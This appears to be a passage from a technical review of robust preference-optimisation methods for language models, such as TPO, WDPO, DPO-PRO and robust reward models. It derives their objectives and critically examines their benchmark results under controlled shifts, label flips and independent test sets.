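Jian and Yang's TPO guards against simultaneous changes in group shares, prompts and labels, with a separate radius for each, but leaves the response pairs fixed. The adversary chooses the three changes independently, so one can work out the worst case in steps, starting with the labels.

The adversary may reverse a recorded label with any probability $\varepsilon$ up to $\rho$. The expected loss is

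$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m.$$

If the margin $m$ is positive, the expected loss is largest when $\varepsilon = \rho$. If the margin is negative, reversing the label would lower the loss, so the adversary leaves the label unchanged. The worst-case loss is therefore $\ell(m) + \rho\max(m,0)$.

For a positive margin, the slope of this loss is

$$-\frac{1}{1+e^m} + \rho.$$

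Setting the slope to zero gives $e^m = (1-\rho)/\rho$, so the best margin is

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

The slope is negative below this value and positive above it, so $m^*$ is a minimum when $\rho$ is between 0 and 0.5. A radius of 0.1 gives a target margin of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, at which the policy predicts the recorded preference with 90% confidence. The target is 4.6 for a radius of 0.01 and zero for a radius of 0.5 or more.

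This gives every pair a finite target, which DPO lacks. The policy can still move far from the reference model, because a margin of 2.2 at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds between the two responses by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. The target is 90% confidence for every pair in a group, whether the pair involves a plain factual correction or a matter of taste. DPO-PRO can treat these cases differently if it has reliable estimates of agreement.

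Conservative DPO has the same target margin as TPO, but it also weakens the gradient on pairs that the policy gets wrong, which TPO leaves at full strength. Jian and Yang list TPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO as protecting against preference-level shift, even though the label penalties in TPO and rDPO have opposite signs. Developers would therefore need different methods from that list depending on whether they want to correct past labeling mistakes or expect preferences to change.

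TPO adds a small change $\delta$ to the prompt embedding and searches for the $\delta$ that maximises the label-robust loss minus $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt embedding, the maximising $\delta$, when small, is about $g/\gamma$ and raises the penalised loss by about $\|g\|^2/(2\gamma)$. TPO's set allows no change to the responses, unlike WDPO's general set. The algorithm finds $\delta$ by repeated gradient steps, each of which adds computation.

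Finally, TPO increases the weights of groups with high losses, but keeps the weights within a total variation radius of the groups' shares of the training data. If the data is 90% from developers and 10% from teachers, and the radius is 0.4, the teachers' weight can rise to at most 50%. If the loss after the earlier steps is 0.3 for developers and 0.8 for teachers, the objective is 0.55 instead of the ordinary average of 0.35. Group Robust Preference Optimization would use 0.8, because it puts no limit on the weights.

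Jian and Yang prove that the parameter error shrinks at a rate of about $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of pairs in the smallest group. Adding pairs from the larger groups doesn't improve this rate. The theorem covers log-linear policies and assumes that the data still cover all features after the adversary changes the prompts. It also treats $\gamma$ as fixed, as the algorithm does, although the exact worst case would require choosing the best $\gamma$ at every step.

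TPO keeps the response pairs fixed, so it doesn't prepare a policy for new kinds of responses, including those the policy begins to generate during tuning. Developers also have to set three radii without data from future users.

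## What do tests with a controlled shift show?

Robust objectives usually beat ordinary DPO in tests where the experimenter chooses the shift, but the advantage varies between models and sometimes appears even when nothing has shifted. In these tests, the experimenter fixes the labelling rule, trains every method on the same kind of data, and then changes one known part of it. This separates effects that are mixed together in transfers between public datasets, but the data are less realistic. Models supply the preferences instead of people in all but one test, which uses survey answers. No policy in the Emotion, ArmoRM and label-flip tests below has more than four billion parameters.

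### The Emotion test

Xu and colleagues based their test on Emotion, a dataset of short English social-media texts labelled with emotions such as joy or fear. The test has five steps:

1. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learns to score texts between 0 and 1 for each of five emotions: sadness, joy, love, anger and fear. It trains on combinations of up to three texts, so one text can score highly for several emotions. This is the reward model.
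2. Another copy of GPT-2 learns to write texts like those in the dataset. This is the starting policy.
3. The policy receives the first four tokens of each text and writes two continuations.
4. A mixture of the anger and fear scores determines how likely each continuation is to be preferred, through the Bradley–Terry model.
5. The researchers train policies on these labels, then score the policies' own texts with different mixtures.

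The main version of the mixture is a weighted average:

$$r_\alpha(y) = \alpha\, r_{\text{anger}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{fear}}(y).$$

Training uses $\alpha = 0.1$, so fear counts nine times as much as anger. Testing varies $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Suppose one continuation scores 0.9 for fear and 0.1 for anger, and the other the reverse. Their training rewards are 0.82 and 0.18, which gives the fearful text a 65% chance of being preferred. At $\alpha = 0.9$, its chance would be 35%. Another version of the test uses the geometric mixture $r_{\text{anger}}^{\alpha}\, r_{\text{fear}}^{1-\alpha}$, which is low whenever a text scores near zero on a heavily weighted emotion.

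DPO did best near the training weight, and its reward fell considerably as the test moved towards anger. With both kinds of mixture, WDPO and KLDPO were much more stable and beat DPO under the shift. Xu and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of values.

Testing the weighted average at eleven weights gives no more information than testing it at two. If a policy's texts average $a$ for anger and $f$ for fear, its average reward is $\alpha a + (1-\alpha) f$, which is a straight line from $f$ at $\alpha = 0$ to $a$ at $\alpha = 1$. In an invented example, DPO's texts average 0.7 for fear and 0.4 for anger, while a robust policy's average 0.65 and 0.6. DPO is ahead when $\alpha$ is below 0.2 and behind when it is higher. A flat curve means that the texts are about as angry as they are fearful. The comparison also includes no policy trained at the new weight, so it doesn't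 show how much of DPO's lost reward any method could have recovered.

### A shift that fits the ambiguity set

The labelling rule in the Emotion test gives an advantage to methods that reweight pairs. Both emotion scores lie between 0 and 1, so two texts can differ by at most 1 in reward, and neither can be preferred with a probability above 73%. The angrier text will be labelled as preferred in many training pairs, even though the rule favours fear. KLDPO can train the model for a shift towards anger by giving those pairs more weight.

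The shift is also small when measured by KL divergence. In the example, moving $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 reverses the preference from 65% to 35%, a divergence of 0.20. Changing the mixing weight can't produce a divergence above 0.46, so an ambiguity set with that radius includes every shift in the test. If a real population's preference reversed from 90% to 10%, the divergence would be 1.76, and a dataset with one label per pair might contain few examples of the new preference.

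The test is a reasonable check that the algorithms behave as their theory predicts, but it is weak evidence about users whose preferences are missing from the training data. It also gives little guidance on how strong to make a robust objective. Xu and colleagues set WDPO's robustness parameter between 50 and 100 in this test, but to 0.005 or 0.01 in their experiments with Llama models.

### DRO-REBEL on the same test

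Sahu and Wells repeated the test with seven methods: DPO, WDPO, KLDPO, ordinary REBEL, and the Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared versions of DRO-REBEL. DPO and REBEL again lost reward as the mixing weight moved away from 0.1. WDPO and KLDPO were only modestly better than DPO. The robust versions of REBEL did better, and the chi-squared version was the most stable.

These results are also plotted as curves, and each point is an average over only 64 prompts. If the rewards of individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of each point is about 0.04, so small gaps between curves could be due to chance.

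REBEL also receives better feedback than DPO. For the two continuations in the example, REBEL learns from the exact reward difference of 0.64, while DPO gets a single label that has a 35% chance of favouring the lower-scoring text. Each method trained on 2,560 new pairs (40 batches of 64), which is few enough for this noise to matter. DRO-REBEL's advantage over KLDPO and WDPO may therefore come partly from the better feedback. Comparing it with ordinary REBEL is fairer because both use reward differences, and the robust versions were more stable in that comparison too.

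### TPO's four shifts

Jian and Yang turned the Emotion test into a benchmark with several kinds of shift. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B as policies and a Qwen model to score emotions. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight continuations, and the ones with the highest and lowest mixed rewards became a pair. Unlike in the original test, the higher-scoring text always won. The researchers then changed the data in four ways:

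- **Group shares.** K-means clustering divided the data into six groups, which made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data. In testing, all six had equal shares.
- **Prompts.** A synonym replaced at most one word in each prompt, chosen from a short list such as "happy" and "afraid".
- **Preferences.** The weight on anger rose from 0.2 to 0.8.
- **Combined.** All three changes happened together.

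The measure was pairwise accuracy, not the reward of newly written texts. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Model and method | No shift | Group shares | Prompts | Preferences | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DPO | 86.9 / 77.8 | 81.8 / 76.2 | 83.2 / 77.0 | 82.9 / 78.2 | 82.6 / 76.4 |
| Qwen, WDPO | 84.9 / 84.1 | 82.7 / 78.9 | 85.1 / 82.2 | 84.0 / 81.5 | 84.2 / 78.8 |
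| Qwen, TPO | 87.0 / 85.1 | 84.6 / 81.7 | 85.5 / 82.6 | 85.4 / 82.3 | 85.3 / 79.9 |
| Llama, DPO | 88.8 / 86.2 | 88.2 / 83.4 | 87.8 / 85.4 | 86.9 / 81.4 | 87.4 / 82.6 |
| Llama, WDPO | 87.5 / 84.2 | 87.2 / 80.9 | 87.8 / 85.8 | 85.3 / 79.7 | 86.7 / 81.2 |
| Llama, TPO | 90.6 / 87.6 | 89.1 / 83.5 | 89.1 / 86.7 | 88.3 / 81.3 | 88.3 / 83.2 |

WDPO beats DPO on nine of the ten measures with Qwen, but with Llama it trails on all of them except worst-group accuracy on changed prompts. Some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, but the results don't support a general advantage for WDPO. One possible explanation is that DPO was already more robust with Llama, where its average accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points under any shift, compared with 5.1 points with Qwen. WDPO's penalty may therefore have hurt Llama's performance more than it helped.

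The preferences also changed less than one might expect from the move from 0.2 to 0.8. DPO lost only 3.9 points with Qwen and 1.8 with Llama. Randomly reversing about 5% of the test labels for Qwen and 2% for Llama would have had the same effect. Most of the new preferences must therefore have remained predictable from the old ones, which would not be the case for two groups of users who want opposite answers.

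TPO had the highest average accuracy in every column. With Qwen, its lead over DPO grew from 0.1 points without a shift to between 2.3 and 2.8 points with one, as expected from a robust objective. TPO was also a better way to train Llama on this dataset, but its lead there shrank from 1.8 points without a shift to between 0.9 and 1.3 with one.

TPO's protections don't always work best against the shifts they were designed for. Jian and Yang tested each of the three separately. When preferences changed, the Qwen version protected only against changed prompts averaged 85.0%, compared with 83.3% for the version protected only against changed labels. When group shares changed, protection against changed prompts also gave higher worst-group accuracy than protection against changed group shares (80.4% versus 76.8%). Perturbing the prompts may work partly as general regularisation, which discourages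 a model from fitting accidental details of its training data.

The test shift in group shares was also outside TPO's ambiguity set, so TPO's worst-case objective didn't cover it, even though TPO's accuracy improved. The total variation distance between the training shares and the equal shares used in the test is 0.32, and the largest group radius the researchers tried was 0.2.

The researchers chose all settings using validation data without a shift, so they could not tune TPO to the test shifts. But TPO has many settings, and the search ranges allow 640 combinations. Its gains with larger models also depend partly on a weak baseline. With Llama 3.2 3B, TPO's average accuracy across the four shifts was 5.2 points above DPO's, but DPO was less accurate with this model than with the 1B version even without a shift. Jian and Yang observe that, within each model family, TPO gained more where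 DPO did worse.

Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs with high losses, came last of the seven methods on every measure with Llama. This is unsurprising because the labels in this test follow the scoring rule exactly. A pair that the policy gets wrong is likely to be difficult or unusual rather than mislabelled, so reducing its weight removes useful information.

### Training and testing on scores from ArmoRM

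A similar test uses ArmoRM, which gives each response 19 scores for qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety, as well as an overall score. Xu and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B write two responses to each prompt from HelpSteer2. They labelled each pair of responses using the equally weighted average of two scores, then evaluated the tuned policies on five ArmoRM scores: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and the overall score. They repeated this with three different pairs of training scores, including truthfulness with complexity and correctness with helpfulness.

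WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five scores in all three cases. They did so even on correctness and helpfulness when those were the training scores, so the gains don't come only from resistance to a shift. All policies trained for four passes through the data, and DPO may have overfitted. A DPO policy stopped earlier would be a useful comparison.

In further experiments, the researchers trained on equal mixtures of two scores and varied the proportions in testing. The robust methods again did better, particularly WDPO on a mixture of helpfulness and coherence. As in the Emotion test, each policy's result changes linearly with the proportions and is determined by the policy's average on each of the two scores.

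Sahu and Wells also ran an ArmoRM test of the same seven methods, with 128 prompts. DPO and REBEL did noticeably worse on scores that training had not used. WDPO and KLDPO recovered some of the loss, and the robust versions of REBEL recovered more.

The scores left out of training are not independent of those used in it, because ArmoRM produces all of them. If ArmoRM wrongly gives long answers higher scores for correctness, helpfulness and coherence, a policy can raise all three by writing longer answers. The overall score also depends on the other scores. A policy that does well across these scores has generalised to scores it wasn't trained on, but they are still ArmoRM's scores, and people, or even another reward model, might not rate its answers as highly.

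### Reversing the training labels

Label-flip tests corrupt the training labels and keep the test labels clean. Kim and colleagues used UltraFeedback prompts and responses, and treated the preferences of a reward model called Eurus 7B as the truth. If Eurus gives the first response a probability $q^*$ of being preferred, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ changes the training probability to

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,q^* + \varepsilon\,(1-q^*).$$

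They trained Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3.8 billion parameters, at flip rates of 0, 30% and 60%. GPT-4o mini then compared the policies' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset, and Eurus also scored the answers:

| Method | Win rate, no flips | 30% | 60% | Eurus score, no flips | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% | 898 | 754 | 419 |
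| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% | 924 | 713 | 447 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.03$ | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% | 913 | 695 | 500 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% | 781 | 656 | 499 |

DPO-PRO trails both other methods at a flip rate of 30% and leads at 60%. Kim and colleagues describe this as greater robustness to heavy noise, but a flip rate above 50% also reverses which response the labels favour. If the true preference for a response is 90%, its training probability is 66% at a flip rate of 30% but only 42% at 60%, so at the higher rate the labels favour the wrong response.

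A method that follows the labels closely therefore helps at 30% and does harm at 60%. If training can adjust each margin freely, DPO fits the training probabilities of 66% and 42%. DPO-PRO with a radius of 0.1 fits 51% and 50%, so it learns almost nothing from this pair either way. This lowers its accuracy when the labels are mostly right but protects it when they are mostly wrong. The comparison doesn't include the policy before preference tuning, which would be a useful baseline at 60% because it has learned nothing from the reversed labels.

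The test also gives DPO-PRO the exact training probability for every pair. Most merged datasets have only one label per pair, which would make DPO-PRO identical to ordinary DPO.

Kim and colleagues ran a second test on the maternal health programme described earlier, simulating 2,100 women and 210 phone calls a week. Reversing 30% of the preferences improved the choice of whom to phone, as measured by human-designed reward functions. DPO's score rose from 5,465 to 5,707, and DPO-PRO's, with a radius of 0.3, from 5,797 to 5,905. The researchers suggest that the original labels, which came from a language model, were already unreliable, and that the added noise kept the policies from fitting the labels' errors. DPO-PRO's higher scores are encouraging, but this is a poor test of resistance to corruption because reversing preferences improved every method's score.

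Jian and Yang reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels in their Emotion benchmark, which used Llama 3.2 1B. When they chose the pairs at random, rDPO did best, as expected, since it corrects for random flips. TPO generally beat DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. When they instead reversed the pairs with the largest reward differences, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at high ones.

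The researchers chose each method's settings using clean validation labels. A developer with a corrupted dataset would first have to get such labels. Because the test labels are also clean, these experiments are more informative about correcting past mistakes than about new users who disagree with the annotators.

### Real differences between countries

Group Robust Preference Optimization uses a more realistic test, because its groups come from people's recorded opinions. Ramesh and colleagues tuned a language model on survey data from several countries and treated each country as a group. They report that their method improved results for the worst-off groups and reduced differences in loss between groups.

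The test suits the method well because it provides group labels and every tested country appears in the training data. It therefore measures whether training can serve known groups more evenly, but not whether a policy will suit a country missing from the data. A choice among survey answers is also easier to score than written advice, where people may agree on the content but prefer different lengths or tones.

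Group Robust Preference Optimization helped less in Jian and Yang's benchmark, which tested a form of it: the version of TPO that protects only against changed group shares. When the six groups had equal shares in testing, this version's worst-group accuracy was 76.8% with Qwen, against 76.2% for DPO, and 83.4% for both methods with Llama. The groups came from clustering texts, and all followed the same labelling rule. Group weights may be more useful when groups have different preferences, as people in different countries often do.

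### Asking for an unusual preference

A policy can also meet an unfamiliar preference because a user states it directly. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, represent a preference as an angle $\theta$ that sets the balance between helpfulness and verbosity. A response with helpfulness $h$ and verbosity $v$ gets the score

$$h\cos\theta + v\sin\theta.$$

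At an angle of 0°, only helpfulness counts, while at 40° helpfulness has a weight of 0.77 and verbosity 0.64. Training data usually cover a narrow range of angles, so the experimenter can create a shift by asking for an angle outside that range.

Robust Preference Selection changes how responses are generated without changing the policy. If the user asks for 40°, the policy writes responses for several nearby angles, such as 30° and 35°. A reward model scores all of them using the weights for 40°, and the user receives the best one. The baseline also picks the best of the same number of responses, but generates them all at 40°, so neither method gets more attempts.

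Mao and colleagues used prompts from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 to test policies trained in three ways, including DPO and supervised training. In the best result, their method won 69% of comparisons with the baseline on angles that were rare in training. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference.

The researchers also offer a proof that the method beats the baseline. The proof assumes that the policy writes better responses for nearby angles than for the requested one, and that a response's score changes little between those angles. They checked the second assumption on HelpSteer2, where scores at angles 5° or 10° apart correlated at 0.98 to 0.99.

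The first assumption is too weak for the proof. It is that responses for nearby angles have a higher average score than those for the requested angle, but the score of the best of several responses also depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose responses for nearby angles always score 0.6, while those for the requested angle score 0 or 1 with equal probability. The nearby angles have the higher average, but the best of five responses averages 0.6 for them and 0.97 for the requested angle. The proof works only under the stronger assumption that responses for nearby angles are at least as likely as those for the requested angle to exceed any given score.

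Robust Preference Selection also requires several responses for every request and a reward model that stays accurate for unusual preferences. The method can help a user who knows what balance they want and can express it as an angle, but it cannot detect when a new group of users has different preferences than the annotators.

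## Do robust objectives help on independently made test sets?

Robust objectives have raised some scores on test sets built by other researchers, but most gains over a well-trained baseline are only a point or two, and several disappear with another base model or training recipe. These results are harder to interpret than results from controlled shifts, because nobody chose how the test would differ from the training data. A better score may come from resistance to the shift, better training in general, or comparison with a badly trained baseline.

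### What the test sets contain

Six test sets are common in this research:

| Test set | Contents | Score | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH-Alignment | 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other qualities | Pairwise accuracy | Mainly reward-model research |
| MT-Bench human judgements | About 3,300 human comparisons of six models' answers to 80 questions | Pairwise accuracy | Mainly reward-model research |
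| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs in 23 subsets | Pairwise accuracy | RewardBench 2 succeeded it in 2025 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | Win rate according to a language model | Still common in papers |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena | Win rate according to a language model | A second version appeared in 2025 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | Six tests of general ability with 39 sub-tasks | Mostly the share of correct answers | Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in 2025, but researchers still run the tests |

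HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench and RewardBench contain ready-made pairs of responses, so they are suitable for testing reward models. RewardBench measures correctness as much as taste. Its coding pairs match a working program with a buggy one, and its mathematics pairs match a human-written solution with a wrong one from a language model. Some of its pairs also come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so good results on RewardBench and MT-Bench are not fully independent evidence.

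AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test the answers a policy writes, which are closer to what users receive. Mandal et al., Xu et al., and Jian and Yang used neither benchmark. PEPO's higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are the closest evidence, but PEPO guards against poorly covered responses, not new users or prompts.

The Open LLM Leaderboard shows whether preference tuning has improved or damaged abilities such as solving mathematics problems and following precise instructions, but it doesn't measure preferences.

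### Robust reward models trained on Unified-Feedback

A protocol from Yang and colleagues makes some of these results comparable. They train reward models on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, then test them on held-out pairs and on HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench and RewardBench, whose prompts and responses differ from the training data.

Mandal and colleagues used the same protocol for their total variation objective, with Gemma 2B as the main base model. The table gives accuracies on RewardBench in percent. All columns but the last are averages over five runs:

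| Radius | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Average in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 | 71.7 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 | 73.3 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 | 74.6 |
| 0.6 | 82.3 | 33.6 | 58.2 | 50.5 | 56.2 | 71.8 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 | 73.4 |

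The best radius, 0.2, raises the average by 0.6 points, about one standard error of that difference. The gain comes entirely from Reasoning and, to a much smaller extent, Chat. The Chat-Hard score falls by 2.5 points, more than three times its standard error, so the decline is better established than the improvement in the average.

Chat-Hard is also the category where a robust reward model ought to help most. Many of its rejected responses are fluent and detailed but don't do what the user asked, so a model that has learned to reward polish will score them above the chosen ones. The ordinary reward model is already less accurate than random guessing on this category, and accuracy falls further as the radius grows to 0.4.

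The pattern was similar with a larger base model, Mistral 7B, although Mandal and colleagues report only one run for each radius. The model averaged 79.3% on RewardBench with ordinary training, 77.6% with robust training at a radius of 0.1, and 78.8% at 0.2. Its Chat-Hard score fell from 61.4% with ordinary training to 59.4% at 0.1 and 56.1% at 0.2.

### The reasoning gains depend on the run

At a radius of 0.4, the single run in the last column has the best score in the table, while the five-run average has dropped by 11 points. At a radius of 1.0, the single run scores 73.4% and the five runs average 46.4%. If the single run was one of those five, the other four averaged about 40%.

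The likely explanation is that a large radius makes training unreliable. At 0.4, the adversary moves 40% of the weight in every batch to the hardest pair, which may be mislabelled. Some runs succeed despite this, while others fail. Consistent with this explanation, the standard error of the average grows from 0.4 points under ordinary training to 8.7 at a radius of 1.0.

Mandal and colleagues highlight large improvements from the single run on parts of the reasoning category. The largest is on the mathematics pairs, where accuracy rises from 47.7% to 71.1% at a radius of 0.4. But at that radius, the five-run average for reasoning falls from 66.8% to 52.1%. A developer who chose 0.4 because of the mathematics result would probably get a worse reward model.

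The gain at a radius of 0.2 has better support, but it also comes mostly from mathematics. In the single run, accuracy rises by 14 points on the mathematics pairs and by an average of about one point on the six coding subsets. Mathematics makes up half of RewardBench's reasoning score, so those pairs account for seven points of the category's 7.6-point gain.

A reward model that becomes more accurate on the mathematics pairs isn't necessarily better at judging mathematics. A person wrote every preferred solution and a language model wrote every rejected one, so a reward model can gain accuracy by favouring the style of language models less. Mandal and colleagues say that they don't know why a robust objective should help with reasoning.

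On the other two test sets, the robust reward models did about as well as the ordinary one. On HHH-Alignment, the ordinary model scored 83.3% and the robust models scored between 81.0% and 83.8%, so the best of them got about one more pair right. On MT-Bench, the ordinary model scored 72.7% and the robust models scored between 71.9% and 73.6%.

It is unclear how much accuracy a robust objective could recover on these test sets. The ordinary reward model scores higher on HHH-Alignment than on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback, where it reaches 76.5%. As with transfers between preference datasets, measuring the accuracy lost to distribution shift would require a model trained on data like the test set, and neither study includes one.

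### Robust policies improve more, including on familiar data

The results are better for DPO. Mandal and colleagues trained policies on the same 400,000 pairs, and used a much smaller set of 5,000 for reinforcement learning with PPO. These are accuracies in percent at selected radii:

| Policy | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
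| Gemma 2B, robust DPO, radius 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 2B, robust DPO, radius 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| Mistral 7B, robust DPO, radius 0.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| Mistral 7B, robust DPO, radius 0.8 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2B, PPO | 59.8 | 66.9 | 59.9 |
| Gemma 2B, robust PPO, radius 0.1 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 61.6 |

With Gemma and a radius of 0.8, robust DPO gains 3.5 points on Unified-Feedback but only 1.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.4 on MT-Bench. An objective that mainly protected against shift would gain more on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench than on Unified-Feedback. Ordinary DPO probably underfit the training preferences, and the robust weights helped it fit them better. All the policies were trained for one pass through the data at the same learning rate, so training ordinary DPO for longer or at a higher learning rate might have produced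 some of the same improvement.

The Mistral results are the best evidence of robustness in these experiments. At a radius of 0.4, the gain is 2.0 points in-distribution, 5.1 on HHH-Alignment and 4.4 on MT-Bench. Better fitting may still explain part of these gains, but they are larger on the unfamiliar data.

Even so, an ordinary reward model built on Gemma beats every Gemma policy in the table by at least 8 points on each test set. Someone who only needs to predict preferences would gain far more by training a separate reward model than by making DPO robust.

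PPO gained less. With Gemma, a radius of 0.1 helped on both outside test sets, but every other radius gave a slightly lower MT-Bench score than ordinary PPO. With Mistral, robust PPO seemed to raise MT-Bench accuracy from 31.3% to 57.8%, but that gain is mostly due to ordinary PPO having failed in that experiment. Ordinary PPO also scored only 36.8% on Unified-Feedback, and even the best robust version scored below 50% on that test set.

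On RewardBench, Mandal and colleagues count a PPO policy as correct if it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This is the ranking accuracy that Chen and colleagues recommend, and it depends strongly on the reference model. Robust PPO with a radius of 0.1 raised average accuracy from 48.7% to 52.3%. Accuracy on the mathematics pairs rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, while average accuracy on the coding pairs fell by about four points. The 14.1% score probably reflects the policy's preference for text written by language models, since this measure doesn't subtract the reference model's probabilities.

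### Regularising the hidden states

Yang and colleagues developed another method for the same protocol, the Generalizable Reward Model, which doesn't reweight pairs. To build a reward model, developers normally replace the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a new scoring layer, which starts with random parameters. Early in training, errors from this layer can distort the hidden states, the internal features that the language model learned in pretraining.

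The Generalizable Reward Model keeps the old output layer alongside the new one, and both read the same hidden states. Training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_R + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual reward-model loss, $\alpha$ sets the balance, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is a loss on generating text. In the version that worked most reliably,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w \mid x)\big)\big],$$

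which rewards the old output layer for making the preferred response likely. The hidden states therefore have to remain useful for writing text while they become useful for scoring it. ANCHOR pursues a similar aim by penalising changes to a model's activations directly.

Yang and colleagues derive the idea from a game in which the adversary is a policy rather than a data distribution. The policy maximizes the reward model's scores for its responses, subject to a KL penalty, while the reward model must fit the preferences and keep those scores low. The best policy has the same closed form that DPO uses, and substituting it turns the game into an ordinary loss with three terms: the reward-model loss, a DPO loss and a loss for imitating preferred responses. In the derivation, the policy and the reward model have the same parameters, but in the practical method they share only the hidden states,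 so the derivation motivates the method without guaranteeing its robustness.

The next table compares both studies' reward models, all based on Gemma 2B and trained on 400,000 pairs:

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| With label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
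| With hidden-state regularisation | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 70.8 |
| Mandal and colleagues, ordinary | 76.5 | 83.3 | 72.7 | 72.3 |
| With total variation, radius 0.2 | 76.4 | 82.4 | 72.9 | 72.9 |

Regularisation raises accuracy by 1.1 points in-distribution, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. One would expect larger gains out of distribution from a method that improves generalisation. The benefit is larger with only 40,000 training pairs, where accuracy on HHH-Alignment rises from 70.3% to 78.7%.

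Label smoothing uses the same formula as conservative DPO, so its results roughly indicate how well limiting margins works for reward models. On RewardBench, it helped with 400,000 pairs but lowered the score from 64.5% to 61.1% with 40,000. On HHH-Alignment, it did slightly worse than ordinary training at both dataset sizes.

Hidden-state regularisation appears to help far more than robust weighting, but the two methods were compared with very different baselines. Mandal and colleagues took their training settings from Yang and colleagues, yet their baseline, an ordinary reward model, is 10 points more accurate on HHH-Alignment than Yang and colleagues' baseline. It also outscores the regularised model on every test except MT-Bench, so some unidentified difference in the data or the implementation mattered more than either method. A weaker baseline leaves more room for improvement, and nobody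 has tested regularisation on the stronger one.

A larger experiment suggests that the benefit isn't due entirely to a weak baseline. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with regularisation on another large preference collection, and compared it with an existing reward model with the same base model and training data. Regularisation raised the RewardBench average from 84.7% to 87.0%, with most of the gain in reasoning.

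The researchers also tested whether the regularised reward model was safer to optimise against. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback as the reference for true quality. They trained other reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by this reference model, then used them to select from up to 405 responses to each prompt. As the number of candidates grew, the reference scores of responses selected with some baselines levelled off or fell, while those of responses selected with the regularised model kept rising. The regularised model kept its advantage when the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels. Because the reference model was itself trained on Unified-Feedback, this is evidence about over-optimisation but not about preferences from outside that collection.

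### Some training sources resemble the tests

A test is a weak check of robustness if the training data already contain something similar. Unified-Feedback includes HH-RLHF, and Anthropic made both that dataset and HHH-Alignment. It also includes conversations from Chatbot Arena, whose creators collected the MT-Bench judgements. Mandal and colleagues repeated some of their experiments without one source or the other:

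| Training data | Objective | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | Ordinary | 83.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
| All sources | Robust, radius 0.2 | 82.4 | 72.9 | 73.3 |
| Without HH-RLHF | Ordinary, first run | 78.2 | 75.8 | 73.6 |
| Without HH-RLHF | Ordinary, second run | 79.6 | 73.6 | 73.0 |
| Without HH-RLHF | Robust, radius 0.2 | 80.6 | 74.4 | 73.7 |
| Without Chatbot Arena | Ordinary | 83.8 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
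| Without Chatbot Arena | Robust, radius 0.2 | 84.3 | 72.4 | 72.4 |

Removing HH-RLHF from the training data lowers the ordinary model's accuracy on HHH-Alignment by about four or five points. The two datasets evidently reflect similar preferences, so HHH-Alignment is only partly out-of-distribution for a model trained on the full collection. The drop doesn't show that any test pair appeared in training, since a shared standard for harmless answers could also cause it. Removing Chatbot Arena doesn't lower accuracy on MT-Bench, perhaps because the remaining sources contain similar preferences.

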